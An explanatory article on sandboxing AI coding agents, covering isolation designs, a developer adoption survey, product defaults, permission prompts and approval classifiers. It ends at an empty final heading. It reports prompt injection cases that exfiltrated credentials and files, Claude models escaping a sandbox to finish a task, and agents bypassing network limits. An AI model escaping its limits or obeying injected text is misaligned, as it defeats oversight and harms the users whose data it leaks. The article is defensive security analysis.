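# Sandboxing AI agents: why isolation is hard to enforce across an organisation

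## What it means to sandbox an AI agent, and why it is recommended

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or call services over many steps. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact, and isolation is the separation it should provide between that program and everything outside. Sandboxes were in use long before agents. Web browsers run code from websites inside them, and Android uses them to keep each app out of files that belong to other apps. Security researchers, AI companies and government agencies now recommend sandboxing agents too. However, in a small survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than four in ten users of coding agents ran a sandbox. Several agents that did have one still reached real systems in 2026.

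### What an agent does on a computer

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime, combines the request, the user's stored preferences and descriptions of the available tools into one text, which the model continues. If the continuation is a tool call, such as a query to a weather service, the runtime executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or after a set number of steps.

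Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that two features of the loop matter for security. First, whatever a tool returns goes into the text and can influence the next tool call. Second, the model picks each tool and its arguments while the task runs, so the sequence of calls is not fixed in advance.

When a developer starts a coding agent in a terminal, the operating system treats it as the developer's own process. The agent can open every file the developer can open, reach every address the laptop can reach, and use any credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on a system) in the developer's folders. The task may need only a small part of this access, but narrowing it takes work. There is also a practical reason to grant broad access. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the AI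 company that makes the Claude models, states that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, would be of limited use without the user's files, command line and network.

Under least privilege, an older rule in computer security, a program gets only the access its task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) explains why this rule is hard to apply to agents. A phone app has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task changes as the work proceeds, so nobody can list the exact permissions beforehand. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to guess, and the agent can't finish its task if they allow too little access.

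### The four things a sandbox limits

A sandbox for an agent draws boundaries around computation on the host (the machine the agent runs on), files, the network and credentials.

The limit on computation covers which processes the agent can start or interfere with, how much memory and processor time those processes can use, and how directly they can access the host's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

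A sandbox usually lets an agent write files only in one project folder, but often lets it read files far more widely. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, sandboxed commands in Claude Code could by default read the entire computer except for certain denied folders.

A sandbox's protection depends heavily on its network boundary. A sandboxed agent's outbound connections normally pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist, which lists everything the agent is permitted to reach (allowlists for commands also exist). Podala Narasimha recommends starting with no outbound access and adding little beyond the address of the model. Anthropic warns that file limits and network limits are only effective together, because an agent with free network access can send away any key it can read, and an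 agent that can write anywhere can alter the system until it gains network access. Prasakis adds that the network boundary also protects outsiders by preventing a hostile agent from using the sandbox to attack them.

Credentials need separate treatment because a stolen key usually works from anywhere. The safest design keeps them out of the sandbox entirely. In Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's token for GitHub, a service that hosts code repositories, and issues narrower credentials for use inside. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, gets a token that lasts for one session and can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

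### Three families of isolation

Sandboxes also differ in where the boundary lies, and Prasakis sorts them on that basis into three families: shared kernel, language runtime and separate kernel.

A container is a sandbox whose programs share the host machine's kernel. Programs also share the kernel under the lighter restrictions that Claude Code's built-in sandbox relies on, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. All of these sandboxes start quickly, and the lighter ones let the agent use the tools already on the machine. Their weakness is that a single flaw in the shared kernel can be enough for a program to escape the sandbox. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on the company's servers, reduces that risk by placing a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, but this slows programs that make many requests to the kernel.

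A language runtime executes code written in a particular language or format, and it can itself block requests from that code. IronClaw, an open-source personal agent, runs tools in a runtime for WebAssembly, a format for portable programs. The tools can access a workspace folder and approved web addresses. But the runtime only restricts what passes through it. Pirch and colleagues note that IronClaw's protection covers tools the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through a separate tool server, and that a tool with an unrestricted command line would escape the boundary altogether. Tools must also be in a format the runtime can execute, so this approach suits small add-ons better than a developer's full set of compilers and test programs.

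A virtual machine behaves like a whole computer with its own kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start fast. It separates the agent from the host more strongly than a container does, because the agent can't reach the host's kernel and a hostile program would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon runs cloud customers' code in microVMs.

The drawback of sandboxing is mostly inconvenience. Users have to get network ports working, share files across the boundary and set up their tools and logins again, and a Linux microVM on a Mac cannot test a native Mac application. Anthropic at first put all of Cowork in a virtual machine. When the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so the company moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also raised the problem that their monitoring software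 could not see into the virtual machine. Speed seems to be a smaller problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists one design that separates an agent's third-party components with under 30% overhead on most tested queries, and another that saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds.

The choice of family may matter less in practice than the ranking suggests. Prasakis declines to rank microVMs against Seatbelt in general, because which is better depends on the threat. Anthropic reports that its virtual machines, gVisor and filters on kernel requests all held, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself.

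### The argument for sandboxing

Agents do damage for several unrelated reasons. An agent can misread a situation and delete the wrong folder. It can also follow a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in material the agent reads, such as a web page, log line or support ticket, to make it follow their instructions. This works because a language model takes in instructions and data as a single stream, with nothing that reliably separates them. A model may also pursue something nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

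Each of these causes needs a different remedy inside the model, but a sandbox addresses all of them because it limits what the process can reach, whatever led the agent to try. Christodorescu and colleagues write their requirements to hold whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. Podala Narasimha goes further and designs for an attacker who already controls every tool call. Nobody then has to predict how the model will behave to protect a key, for example, because the agent cannot leak a key that is kept outside the sandbox.

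Defences in the model are probabilistic by comparison. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that read like routine set-up instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Since the instructions came from the legitimate user, a filter for suspicious content had nothing to catch. A limit on outbound access, or on which folders the agent could read, would have stopped the transfer.

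A sufficiently capable agent might, however, find a flaw in the sandbox itself. Christodorescu and colleagues take this objection seriously, particularly because agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their network limits in 2026 through a shared service for software packages. They reply that the implementation failed but the principle still holds, since the service could make outside requests for the agents without any check. They add that people can inspect explicit rules, test them and tighten them without losing earlier protections, which is hard to do with a model's dispositions. This seems right, but only if the owner of the sandbox knows every path out of the organisation's systems, including those through services other teams maintain. That knowledge replaces the need to predict the model's behaviour.

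### Access that someone granted on purpose

A sandbox does not prevent the misuse of access that its owner has deliberately allowed. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot function without it. An outside party then reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files through that service to an attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic pass because the destination was on the list. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token, and it now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission for everything the destination can do. The Cowork case shows that sandboxes in general do not live up to the claim, made in Anthropic's post on Claude Code's sandbox, that even a successful prompt injection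 is fully isolated.

A sandbox controls which data an agent can reach, but not what the agent does with that data inside the permitted area. A technique called information-flow control tries to address this by labelling data and tracking the labels as the data moves. It is hard to apply to language models because any part of the output may depend on any part of the input. The safe assumption is that the output carries every label from the input, and before long all the data carries every label. The company that runs the model also receives the prompts and the files the agent reads, whether or not the agent is sandboxed.

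### A failing test

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that builds a feature, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. Suppose a developer gives an agent a similar job, repairing a failing test in a company's web shop. The sandbox starts with one project folder, no network and no credentials. The agent can read the code, but it cannot run the test, which needs missing packages and a database the agent cannot reach. Each thing the agent needs requires another opening in the sandbox's boundary.

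| What the agent needs | Boundary it opens | A narrow way to grant it | What the grant still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| To edit code and run the test | Computation, files | Write access to the project folder only | Damage to anything in that folder |
| Software packages | Network | One package registry on the allowlist | Strangers' code runs inside the sandbox; requests to the registry can carry data out |
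| A test database | Network, credentials | An account that works on the test database alone | Copying or deleting all the test data |
| The code repository | Network, credentials | A token limited to one repository | Any change to the repository that the token permits |

The third column takes time and some knowledge of the company's systems, and the tools often make it easier to grant broad access. Many projects start their test database with Docker, a common program for running containers. In May 2026 Anthropic listed Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and suggested running Docker commands outside it. Letting the sandbox reach Docker's control channel instead would in effect give the agent control of the host machine. Anthropic also warned that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leave the sandbox. A developer who wants the test repaired has good reasons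 to allow Docker and github.com, one at a time, but the sandboxed agent can then reach both the host and the internet.

### From available to enforced

When a company reports that its agents have sandboxes, it may mean any of four things, and Claude Code offers an example of each.

- The sandbox is available. Claude Code ships with one, and the user has to turn it on.
- It is switched on. In the version of May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, for instance because a component was missing, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands without it. A setting could turn this into a hard failure.
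- It is correctly configured. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a control weaker than its owners believe it to be, and such beliefs are easy to get wrong. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restrains shell commands, while its own file-editing tools and any connected tool servers run directly on the host. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, so that it is hard to know how much to trust them.
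- It is enforced on everyone. This takes managed settings, which are configuration that an administrator imposes and a user cannot override, or some control over what people can install.

Anthropic notes that the built-in sandbox is the only kind Claude Code can enforce by itself. This makes it the easiest kind to enforce, but it also covers the least. A team can put a standard container in its repository, but developers can still start the agent outside it unless the company's device management prevents this.

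The gap between correct configuration and enforcement grows with the number of agents. If each of 300 deployments independently has a 0.99 probability of being correctly isolated, the probability that all of them are is 0.99^300, about 5%, and on average three are not. For a 95% chance that all 300 are correctly isolated, each would need a probability of about 0.9998, or one failure in about 5,800.

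These numbers are invented, and independence is the least realistic part of the example. Deployments share templates and default settings, so their failures are correlated. If all 300 copy one configuration that has a 99% chance of being right, there is a 99% chance that every deployment is correctly isolated and a 1% chance that none is. The average number of failures is still three. Most organisations probably fall between these two cases, with a shared default and some exceptions made by individual developers.

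## A survey of developers who use coding agents

Exceptions made by individual developers matter more when fewer people run a sandbox. In 2026 Prasakis asked users of coding agents whether they ran one. He was building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, as a course project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and he wanted to know what put people off existing sandboxes. He recruited through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich, and the university's course forum and chat channels. Eighty people answered his online questionnaire, and 68 of them used coding agents.

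Of those 68 respondents, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had done so and stopped, and 35 (51.5%) never had. The 35 who never had could tick more than one reason. Twenty-one of them (60%) had never considered a sandbox, and nine (25.7%) thought the security benefit was not worth the effort for what they did. Eleven knew of no good option, seven thought the sandboxing built into their agent was enough, and four had looked into sandboxing and found it too difficult.

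Six of the seven developers who had stopped using a sandbox said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Of the 26 who still used one, nine reported no significant difficulties. Prasakis counted quite different setups as sandboxes. Twelve of the current users ran Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product from Docker, nine used a full virtual machine, seven used a shared-kernel tool called nono, and two kept a separate computer for the agent.

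### How much weight the 38% can bear

If the 68 respondents were a random sample of agent users, the 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 68 would be roughly 28% to 50%. The 60% figure is even less precise because it is based on 21 of 35 people, and its interval would be about 44% to 74%.

The respondents were not a random sample. A third of them (23) worked in security, and Prasakis expects real adoption to be "probably significantly lower" than his figure. He does not report sandbox use by profession, so any estimate of the difference is a guess. For example, if 14 of the 23 security specialists and 12 of the other 45 respondents made up the 26 he found running a sandbox, the rate would be about 28% in a workforce where one developer in twenty works in security.

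The survey may undercount isolation, because the seven people who relied on their agent's built-in sandboxing had answered that they had never used an isolation environment. If all seven had the sandbox switched on, the number who had used isolation would rise to 33 of 68, or 49%. Some of them probably had it off, since 87% of the agent users ran Claude Code, and its sandbox stayed off until the user turned it on.

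Prasakis calls the results anecdotal signals. He used them to decide what to build, and he did not put the survey through the university's ethics review because he did not design it to produce generalisable knowledge. The results suggest that most agent users probably don't set up their own sandbox, even in a group with many security specialists, but they are weak evidence for the exact percentage.

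### What makes a sandbox a nuisance

Of the 33 current and former users, eight reported trouble with ports and local networking, eight said they had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. The developer repairing a test in a web shop would run into all three problems.

A web shop under development usually runs on the developer's laptop at an address called localhost, which means "this machine". The developer opens it in a browser through a numbered port. If the agent starts the shop inside a microVM, localhost there refers to the microVM, and the browser outside can't reach the shop until something forwards the port. Similarly, the agent can't use localhost to reach a test database running on the laptop. Three open-source microVM sandboxes, Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, only forward ports that the user names before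 the sandbox starts. A developer who finds midway that the shop needs a second port has to restart the sandbox.

Tools and logins are a problem because a new sandbox, like a new computer, lacks the developer's shell settings, the right compiler version, and the logins for the code repository and the company's package registry. If the sandbox discards its contents on closing, the developer has to set everything up again next time. Copying the logins into the sandbox also gives the agent more credentials to leak.

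Sandboxes can make it harder to share files with an agent. Without a sandbox, a developer can paste a colleague's screenshot of a broken checkout page into the Claude Code session. With Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox or SmolVM, the developer has to open a second terminal window, recall the sandbox's name, work out where the file should go and type a copy command. Many development servers also reload a page when they are notified that a source file has changed. When Prasakis edited a shared file on the Mac, the notification did not reach the sandbox in any of the five products he tested. A server that depends on it would keep showing the old page.

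Fewer people mentioned other problems. Five found managing several sandboxes confusing, five found the first installation too hard, and four complained about speed. In their free-text answers, users asked for sandboxes that are "nearly invisible", and several wanted to save a working setup as a template.

### The 23 tests

Prasakis turned the three main complaints into 23 tests. He listed 22 products, including his own, and kept those that run on the user's own Mac, use a microVM and offer an ordinary command line. Six qualified, but he could not get one, an abandoned project called VibeBox, to work. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task without a workaround. The tasks included opening a port while the sandbox is running and keeping the agent logged in after a restart.

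| Sandbox | Sharing files (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Tools and logins (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis wrote the tests, ran them and built one of the products, which is an obvious problem. He acknowledges this and took some precautions. He fixed the pass criteria before each round, and he scored only whether a feature exists, so that his impression of how pleasant it is to use could not affect the total. He recorded that impression separately, by counting the extra actions a task requires compared with working directly on the Mac.

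These precautions do not cover the choice of tests. Prasakis designed SideKernel around the same complaints he turned into tests, and kept improving it between rounds. Only SideKernel passes the two file-sharing tests that involve copying and pasting between the Mac and a Claude session. Without those two, Docker Sandboxes leads by 19 to 17. But Prasakis was generous to his competitors on at least one test, which involves bringing in an outside file. His definition rules out commands typed on the host, yet he passed three products that need one. Applying the definition strictly would take a point from each and leave SideKernel alone at the top. The tie at 19 therefore means little. The two leaders' seven-point gap over the other three products is harder to explain by the choice of a few tests.

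The tests also can't show whether people who don't use a sandbox would start using any of these. Only the author tried them, and he writes that a better method would have involved several users.

### What SideKernel gives up for convenience

SideKernel denies access by default only in some places, and Prasakis lists the risks he accepts in return.

When a user starts SideKernel in a folder, it automatically gives the agent read and write access to that folder. The argument for this default is that users expect it, because an agent running directly on the Mac would have the same access. The agent can therefore read, change or delete anything in the folder, including any passwords a developer has left there. SideKernel also detects each port that a program opens inside the sandbox and makes it available on the Mac. This solves the problem of reaching sandboxed programs through localhost, but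 a hostile agent could use it to present a malicious service on the developer's own machine.

The compromise does the most harm at the network boundary. SideKernel can block all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's service, but it can't allow any other destination individually. A developer whose agent needs a package from a registry has to reopen access to the whole internet, whereas the other four products can allow the registry alone. SideKernel also keeps no log of the addresses the agent contacts, so a user might never learn that the agent had sent the project folder somewhere.

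In some of SideKernel's features, convenience and security do not conflict. Once the user approves with the Mac's password, SideKernel takes the existing Claude credentials from the system's password store, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds them to the agent's requests. The user does not have to log in again, and the agent does not hold the credentials. The user must also approve each file that enters from outside the shared folder, which takes one command and one click. These features took engineering work but did not require Prasakis to weaken the boundary much. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, so the claim that it is secure rests on its design.

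### Other surveys from 2025 and 2026

We found no larger or independent survey with a figure for sandbox use in these two years, though one may exist. Other large surveys cover agents more generally. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers about the share of their code that agents produce. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a report on a May 2026 poll, 44% of respondents strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% in the previous year's survey, while use of agents grew.

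Two academic studies come closer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Of the remaining respondents, 53% said they restricted what their agents could access, and 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did. "Restricting access" presumably covers a list of forbidden folders as well as a microVM, so 53% is probably an upper limit on sandbox use in this group.

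For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half of those 107 (50.5%) set limits in advance, for instance through configuration or written instructions, though an agent may ignore written instructions. All the studies relied on volunteers and each asked a different question, but their results are compatible and suggest that around half of agent users restrict their agents in some way and a smaller share run a separate sandbox.

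Salerno and colleagues also found that 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant an agent's request when it worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees described watching the agent less closely there. A sandbox can therefore reduce the attention an agent needs, which gives developers a reason to use one even if they aren't worried about attacks. They notice this benefit every day, whereas the protection is invisible until something goes wrong. But relaxed supervision makes a misconfigured sandbox more dangerous, because developers watch the agent less closely in the false belief that it is isolated.

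Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who give agents more autonomy are also more likely to use safeguards. They compared the autonomy that respondents granted in 11 kinds of work with their use of ten safeguards, and found no significant link in any of the 110 comparisons.

### How programmers used earlier sandboxing tools

Adoption of sandboxes was already low before AI agents existed. Operating systems have long offered programmers ways to restrict their own software. The best known on Linux is seccomp, introduced in 2005, which lets a program limit the system calls (requests to the kernel) it can make. If an attacker later takes over the program, the kernel blocks any system call outside the permitted set.

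*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) searched the source code of nearly all the software packages in four open-source operating systems for direct use of sandboxing features. It found such use in 0.68% of packages on Debian, 0.62% on Fedora, 1.48% on OpenBSD and 0.14% on FreeBSD. Debian and Fedora are versions of Linux, which had included seccomp for about 18 years by the time of the search in 2023. Landlock, a newer Linux feature that restricts access to files, appeared only in test code and a sample program.

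These percentages make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. The totals include packages that contain only documentation, which need no sandbox. Many more packages depend on a sandboxed one, about 17% on Debian and 45% on FreeBSD, although the sandbox may protect only a small part of what they do. A few sandboxed programs, such as Firefox, also have a very large number of users.

Programmers who do use these tools also find them hard to get right. In *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025), seven developers with seccomp experience had an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checks a remote server and keeps a log. All seven wanted to allow only what the program needed. Six produced a working sandbox, but no two were alike, and the number of system calls they permitted ranged from 9 to 27.

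Two of the six had built their rules by copying nearly everything a tracing tool recorded while the program ran. Their sandboxes allowed 15 system calls that the program did not need, including one that starts other programs, so an attacker could still have done a lot. One of the two had asked ChatGPT to write the rules, and took longer than anyone else who finished. Another participant tested a completed sandbox and found that it blocked nothing, because the program never activated it. Seven people are far too few for a general estimate, as Alhindi and Hallett say, but two of the six working sandboxes were much too permissive even though the participants were experienced and the program was tiny. A survey that counts sandbox users, as Prasakis's does, does not measure how many of their sandboxes are too permissive.

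Sandboxing an agent should be easier, at least at first, than sandboxing a program with seccomp. A programmer who uses seccomp has to understand how the program works and change its code, and may have to split it in two, whereas someone can run Claude Code in a microVM without changing the agent's code. But predicting what access to allow is even harder for an agent.

### Would better tools close the gap?

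Prasakis asked which usability barriers hinder adoption, and built a more usable sandbox in response. We can use his survey to estimate how far better usability could raise adoption. If an ideal product won over all seven former users and the four people who had found sandboxes too difficult, 37 of the 68 respondents (54%) would use one. If it also won over everyone else who had not ticked "never considered it", including those satisfied with built-in sandboxing, the total would rise to 47 (69%). The remaining 21 had never thought about using a sandbox, so problems with ports or file sharing can't be why they don't use one. The reported barriers come only from the 33 people who had tried sandboxes.

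The 69% is not necessarily a ceiling. People may fail to consider a sandbox because nobody around them runs one, and if so, a more pleasant product could reach them through their colleagues. Alhindi and Hallett cite an earlier survey which found that developers are more likely to adopt a security tool when they see others using it. The prospect of fewer interruptions might also persuade some of them. But in both cases the product would first have to become well known, and easier port forwarding alone does not achieve that.

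The history of sandboxing tools is also evidence against ease of use as the main explanation. A programmer can add OpenBSD's feature, Pledge, with one line of code, but its share of packages was only about twice Debian's. FreeBSD had the lowest share of all, even though a small server program called gmid needed just 28 lines of code for Capsicum, FreeBSD's equivalent of seccomp, and 549 for seccomp itself. Both also required gmid's author to split the program in two.

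Warning developers about the risks may not make them much more likely to use safeguards. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of respondents already knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Most were very concerned about leaked secrets and excessive permissions, but the more concerned respondents were no more likely to use safeguards. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares what prominent programmers have written about their own habits, which also differ. Willison regards a sandbox as the only credible defence against prompt injection, while Steinberger gives his coding agent access to his whole projects folder and does not discuss any further boundary.

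Operating system developers can also sandbox software on behalf of people who have never considered a sandbox. In the 2024 study, Alhindi and Hallett counted the processes running just after a clean installation of each system had started. On OpenBSD, 33 of 36 used its sandboxing features, compared with 5 of 120 on Debian and 3 of 47 on FreeBSD. OpenBSD's developers prioritise security and had themselves sandboxed the software that ships with the system, so its users got those 33 sandboxes without having to choose, install or configure anything.

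## Default settings and permission prompts in coding agents

The makers of coding agents could ship them with the sandbox on by default, as OpenBSD's developers did. OpenAI does this with its coding agent, Codex, and so, with some qualifications, does the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, include a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

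### Four products compared

These products change every few weeks, so each row of the table gives the date of its source. The sources are Anthropic's page on the Claude Code sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. A shell command is one the agent runs as if typing it into a terminal. A classifier is a second model that judges whether an action is safe.

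| Product | On by default? | What the sandbox covers | When a command fails inside it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No | Shell commands and the programs they start | Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the mode, the user, a classifier or nobody approves the retry | The user, unless managed settings require the sandbox |
| Codex, May 2026 | Yes | Commands the model generates | Codex asks to run it outside. The user decides, or a reviewing model if the user has chosen that | The user, unless managed settings forbid it |
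| Cursor, November 2026 | Yes, in the recommended mode | Shell commands that can work within its limits | The agent may rerun it outside after a classifier's review | The user, by changing mode, unless the team's administrator has removed the other modes |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | No | The whole program or individual tools, depending on the set-up | Gemini CLI asks the user to grant extra permissions for that one run | The user, though a company's system settings override the user's settings file |

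Default network access varies widely between coding agents. Codex keeps the network off until the user enables it. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty allowlist and normally asks about each new domain. Cursor's sandbox allows access to a long built-in list of package registries and developer sites, including several cloud storage services and github.com, a domain that Anthropic considers too broad to be safe. Gemini CLI's default profile on a Mac limits where commands can write but leaves the network open, so users who turn the sandbox on don't get the network limits that the file limits depend on.

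Cursor and the default Mac profile of Gemini CLI, like Claude Code, let sandboxed commands read most of the computer, including keys stored in ordinary files. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added a stricter mode that prompts the user before the agent reads anything outside the project, but a user or administrator has to select it.

Claude Code's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so it can still open a folder that a developer has blocked in the sandbox settings. The sandbox's domain allowlist does not apply to the agent's web-fetching tool either. Zed, a code editor company, warns users that its sandbox does not affect the rest of the editor. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes the danger that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files the agent wrote inside it.

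### Was Codex the only one?

According to Stride's *Sandboxing and execution isolation*, a company blog post of 23 July 2026, Codex was the only coding agent with a sandbox on by default in mid-2026. That was right about Claude Code and Gemini CLI but wrong about Cursor. Cursor's changelog shows that Auto-review, a mode that runs shell commands in the sandbox when it can, became the recommended default on 29 May. In July, Cursor's *Run Modes* also listed a blocked network among the sandbox's defaults.

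However, Cursor's default is looser than Codex's. Codex by default asks a person before a command leaves the sandbox. In Cursor, a command that needs more access than the sandbox allows goes to a classifier, and the user is told only if the classifier rejects the command and the agent still tries to run it. Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, and as of May they skipped the sandbox's restrictions, according to Cursor. It is also unclear whether existing Cursor users moved to the new mode. Stride could probably have defended the narrower claim that, of these four products, only Codex both used a sandbox by default and had a person decide whether each command could leave it.

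Stride's broader claim that most coding agents leave the sandbox for the user to turn on seems right. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, also leaves its command-line sandbox optional unless a company's administrator requires it. Google's newer Antigravity products have had the same default. Google directs consumer users to Antigravity because Gemini CLI stopped serving their accounts on 18 June 2026 (*Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*), though companies and people with paid keys can keep using Gemini CLI (Google, 2026). An undated post by the blogger DeepakNess quotes Google's documentation at the time, which listed Antigravity's sandbox as off by default and available only on Macs. He turned the sandbox on, then turned it off again after it kept prompting him to run the same command to repair one of his package manager's folders.

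### Why permission prompts wear out

Without a sandbox, the main safeguard is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve the agent's next action. As of July 2026, Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* listed prompting as the default. The agent proposes a command, the program pauses and shows it, and the user approves it, refuses it or turns off prompts for commands of that kind.

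A developer who reads every permission prompt carefully could catch many harmful commands, but this takes a lot of time. Suppose a developer sees 60 prompts a day, one prompt in 3,000 is harmful, and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. The developer spends 20 minutes a day reading prompts and meets a harmful one about every 50 working days. That is nearly 17 hours of reading per harmful command, and the developer still has to recognise it after about 3,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but as long as harmful commands are rare, most developers will probably start approving prompts without reading them.

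Even when users read a command before approving it, this may not help much, because its effects are often unclear from the text. When the agent in the web shop asks to run the test suite, the command may be only two words long, but it runs whatever code is in the project's test files, which the agent may have just changed.

Makers of coding agents have mostly responded by showing fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced the sandbox as a way to run shell commands without prompting the user. The makandra guidance card *Claude Code Sandbox* warns that a developer without the sandbox will "likely encounter lots of permission dialogs". On 22 May 2026 Cursor stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode, although they can get the same behaviour by leaving their allowlist empty.

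Developers can also avoid prompts by giving standing approvals for certain commands. In Claude Code, if a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. A standing approval for the command also covers the retry, so the developer sees no prompt. A developer who approved all uses of a download tool to stop the interruptions has therefore also approved its use with no network limits.

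The setting that skips prompts altogether has a similar effect, even if a developer has turned on the sandbox to make skipping them safe. In this mode, Claude Code by default retries commands outside the sandbox without asking, and the sandbox's proxy lets commands connect to hosts that are not on the allowlist. Strict sandbox mode disables the retry and a strict allowlist blocks those connections, but a developer has to know to turn them on.

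A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, describes a settings screen that displayed an allowlist of commands in a mode that ignored it. Commands missing from the list ran in the sandbox without approval. This is mostly harmless if the sandbox works, but the user who reported the bug added that the network block on Windows was only "best-effort". Cursor has since merged that mode into another one.

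### Classifiers that approve actions

A coding agent can send approval requests to another model instead of the user. OpenAI offers a reviewer of this kind for Codex, which reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox or making a blocked network request. It checks them for signs that the agent is sending data out, looking for credentials, destroying something or permanently weakening security. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions are blocked. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

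Cursor's classifier also reviews web fetches and calls to tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools. As of November 2026, it used a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback. The classifier can open files on the user's machine, for instance to read a script that a command would run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach or, if the action still seems reasonable, ask the user whether to allow it.

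A classifier predicts what a command will do before it runs, while the operating system enforces a sandbox's limits during the run. Anthropic points out that the sandbox's limits therefore still apply if an approved command does more than its name suggests. Cursor acknowledges that its classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked and block calls the user would have allowed, but gives no rate for either error.

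Even a low error rate can matter when an agent gets several attempts. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful commands, and an agent under an attacker's control tries ten versions of one. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one command will probably block similar ones, but an agent can also learn from each refusal. By contrast, rewording a command doesn't help an agent reach a server if its sandbox has no route to that server.

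A classifier might catch harmful actions that the sandbox allows, because it can take their purpose into account. The sandbox has to let the web shop's agent reach the test database, but it can't distinguish a query from a command that deletes every table. A classifier might flag the deletion because repairing a test doesn't require it. But Codex's reviewer does not examine actions that stay inside the sandbox, and Cursor's examines shell commands only when they run outside it. Both companies use the sandbox for routine commands and a classifier for exits. This saves time and reviewing costs, but an attacker who wants to get out of the sandbox only has to fool the classifier.

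Claude Code's auto mode narrows the network access that sandboxed commands get. When a command needs the network, Claude attaches a list of the hosts the command needs to contact, and a classifier reviews the list and the command together. If the classifier approves, those hosts are open to that one command while it runs. An administrator can switch these lists off by locking the allowlist.

### How an administrator enforces a sandbox

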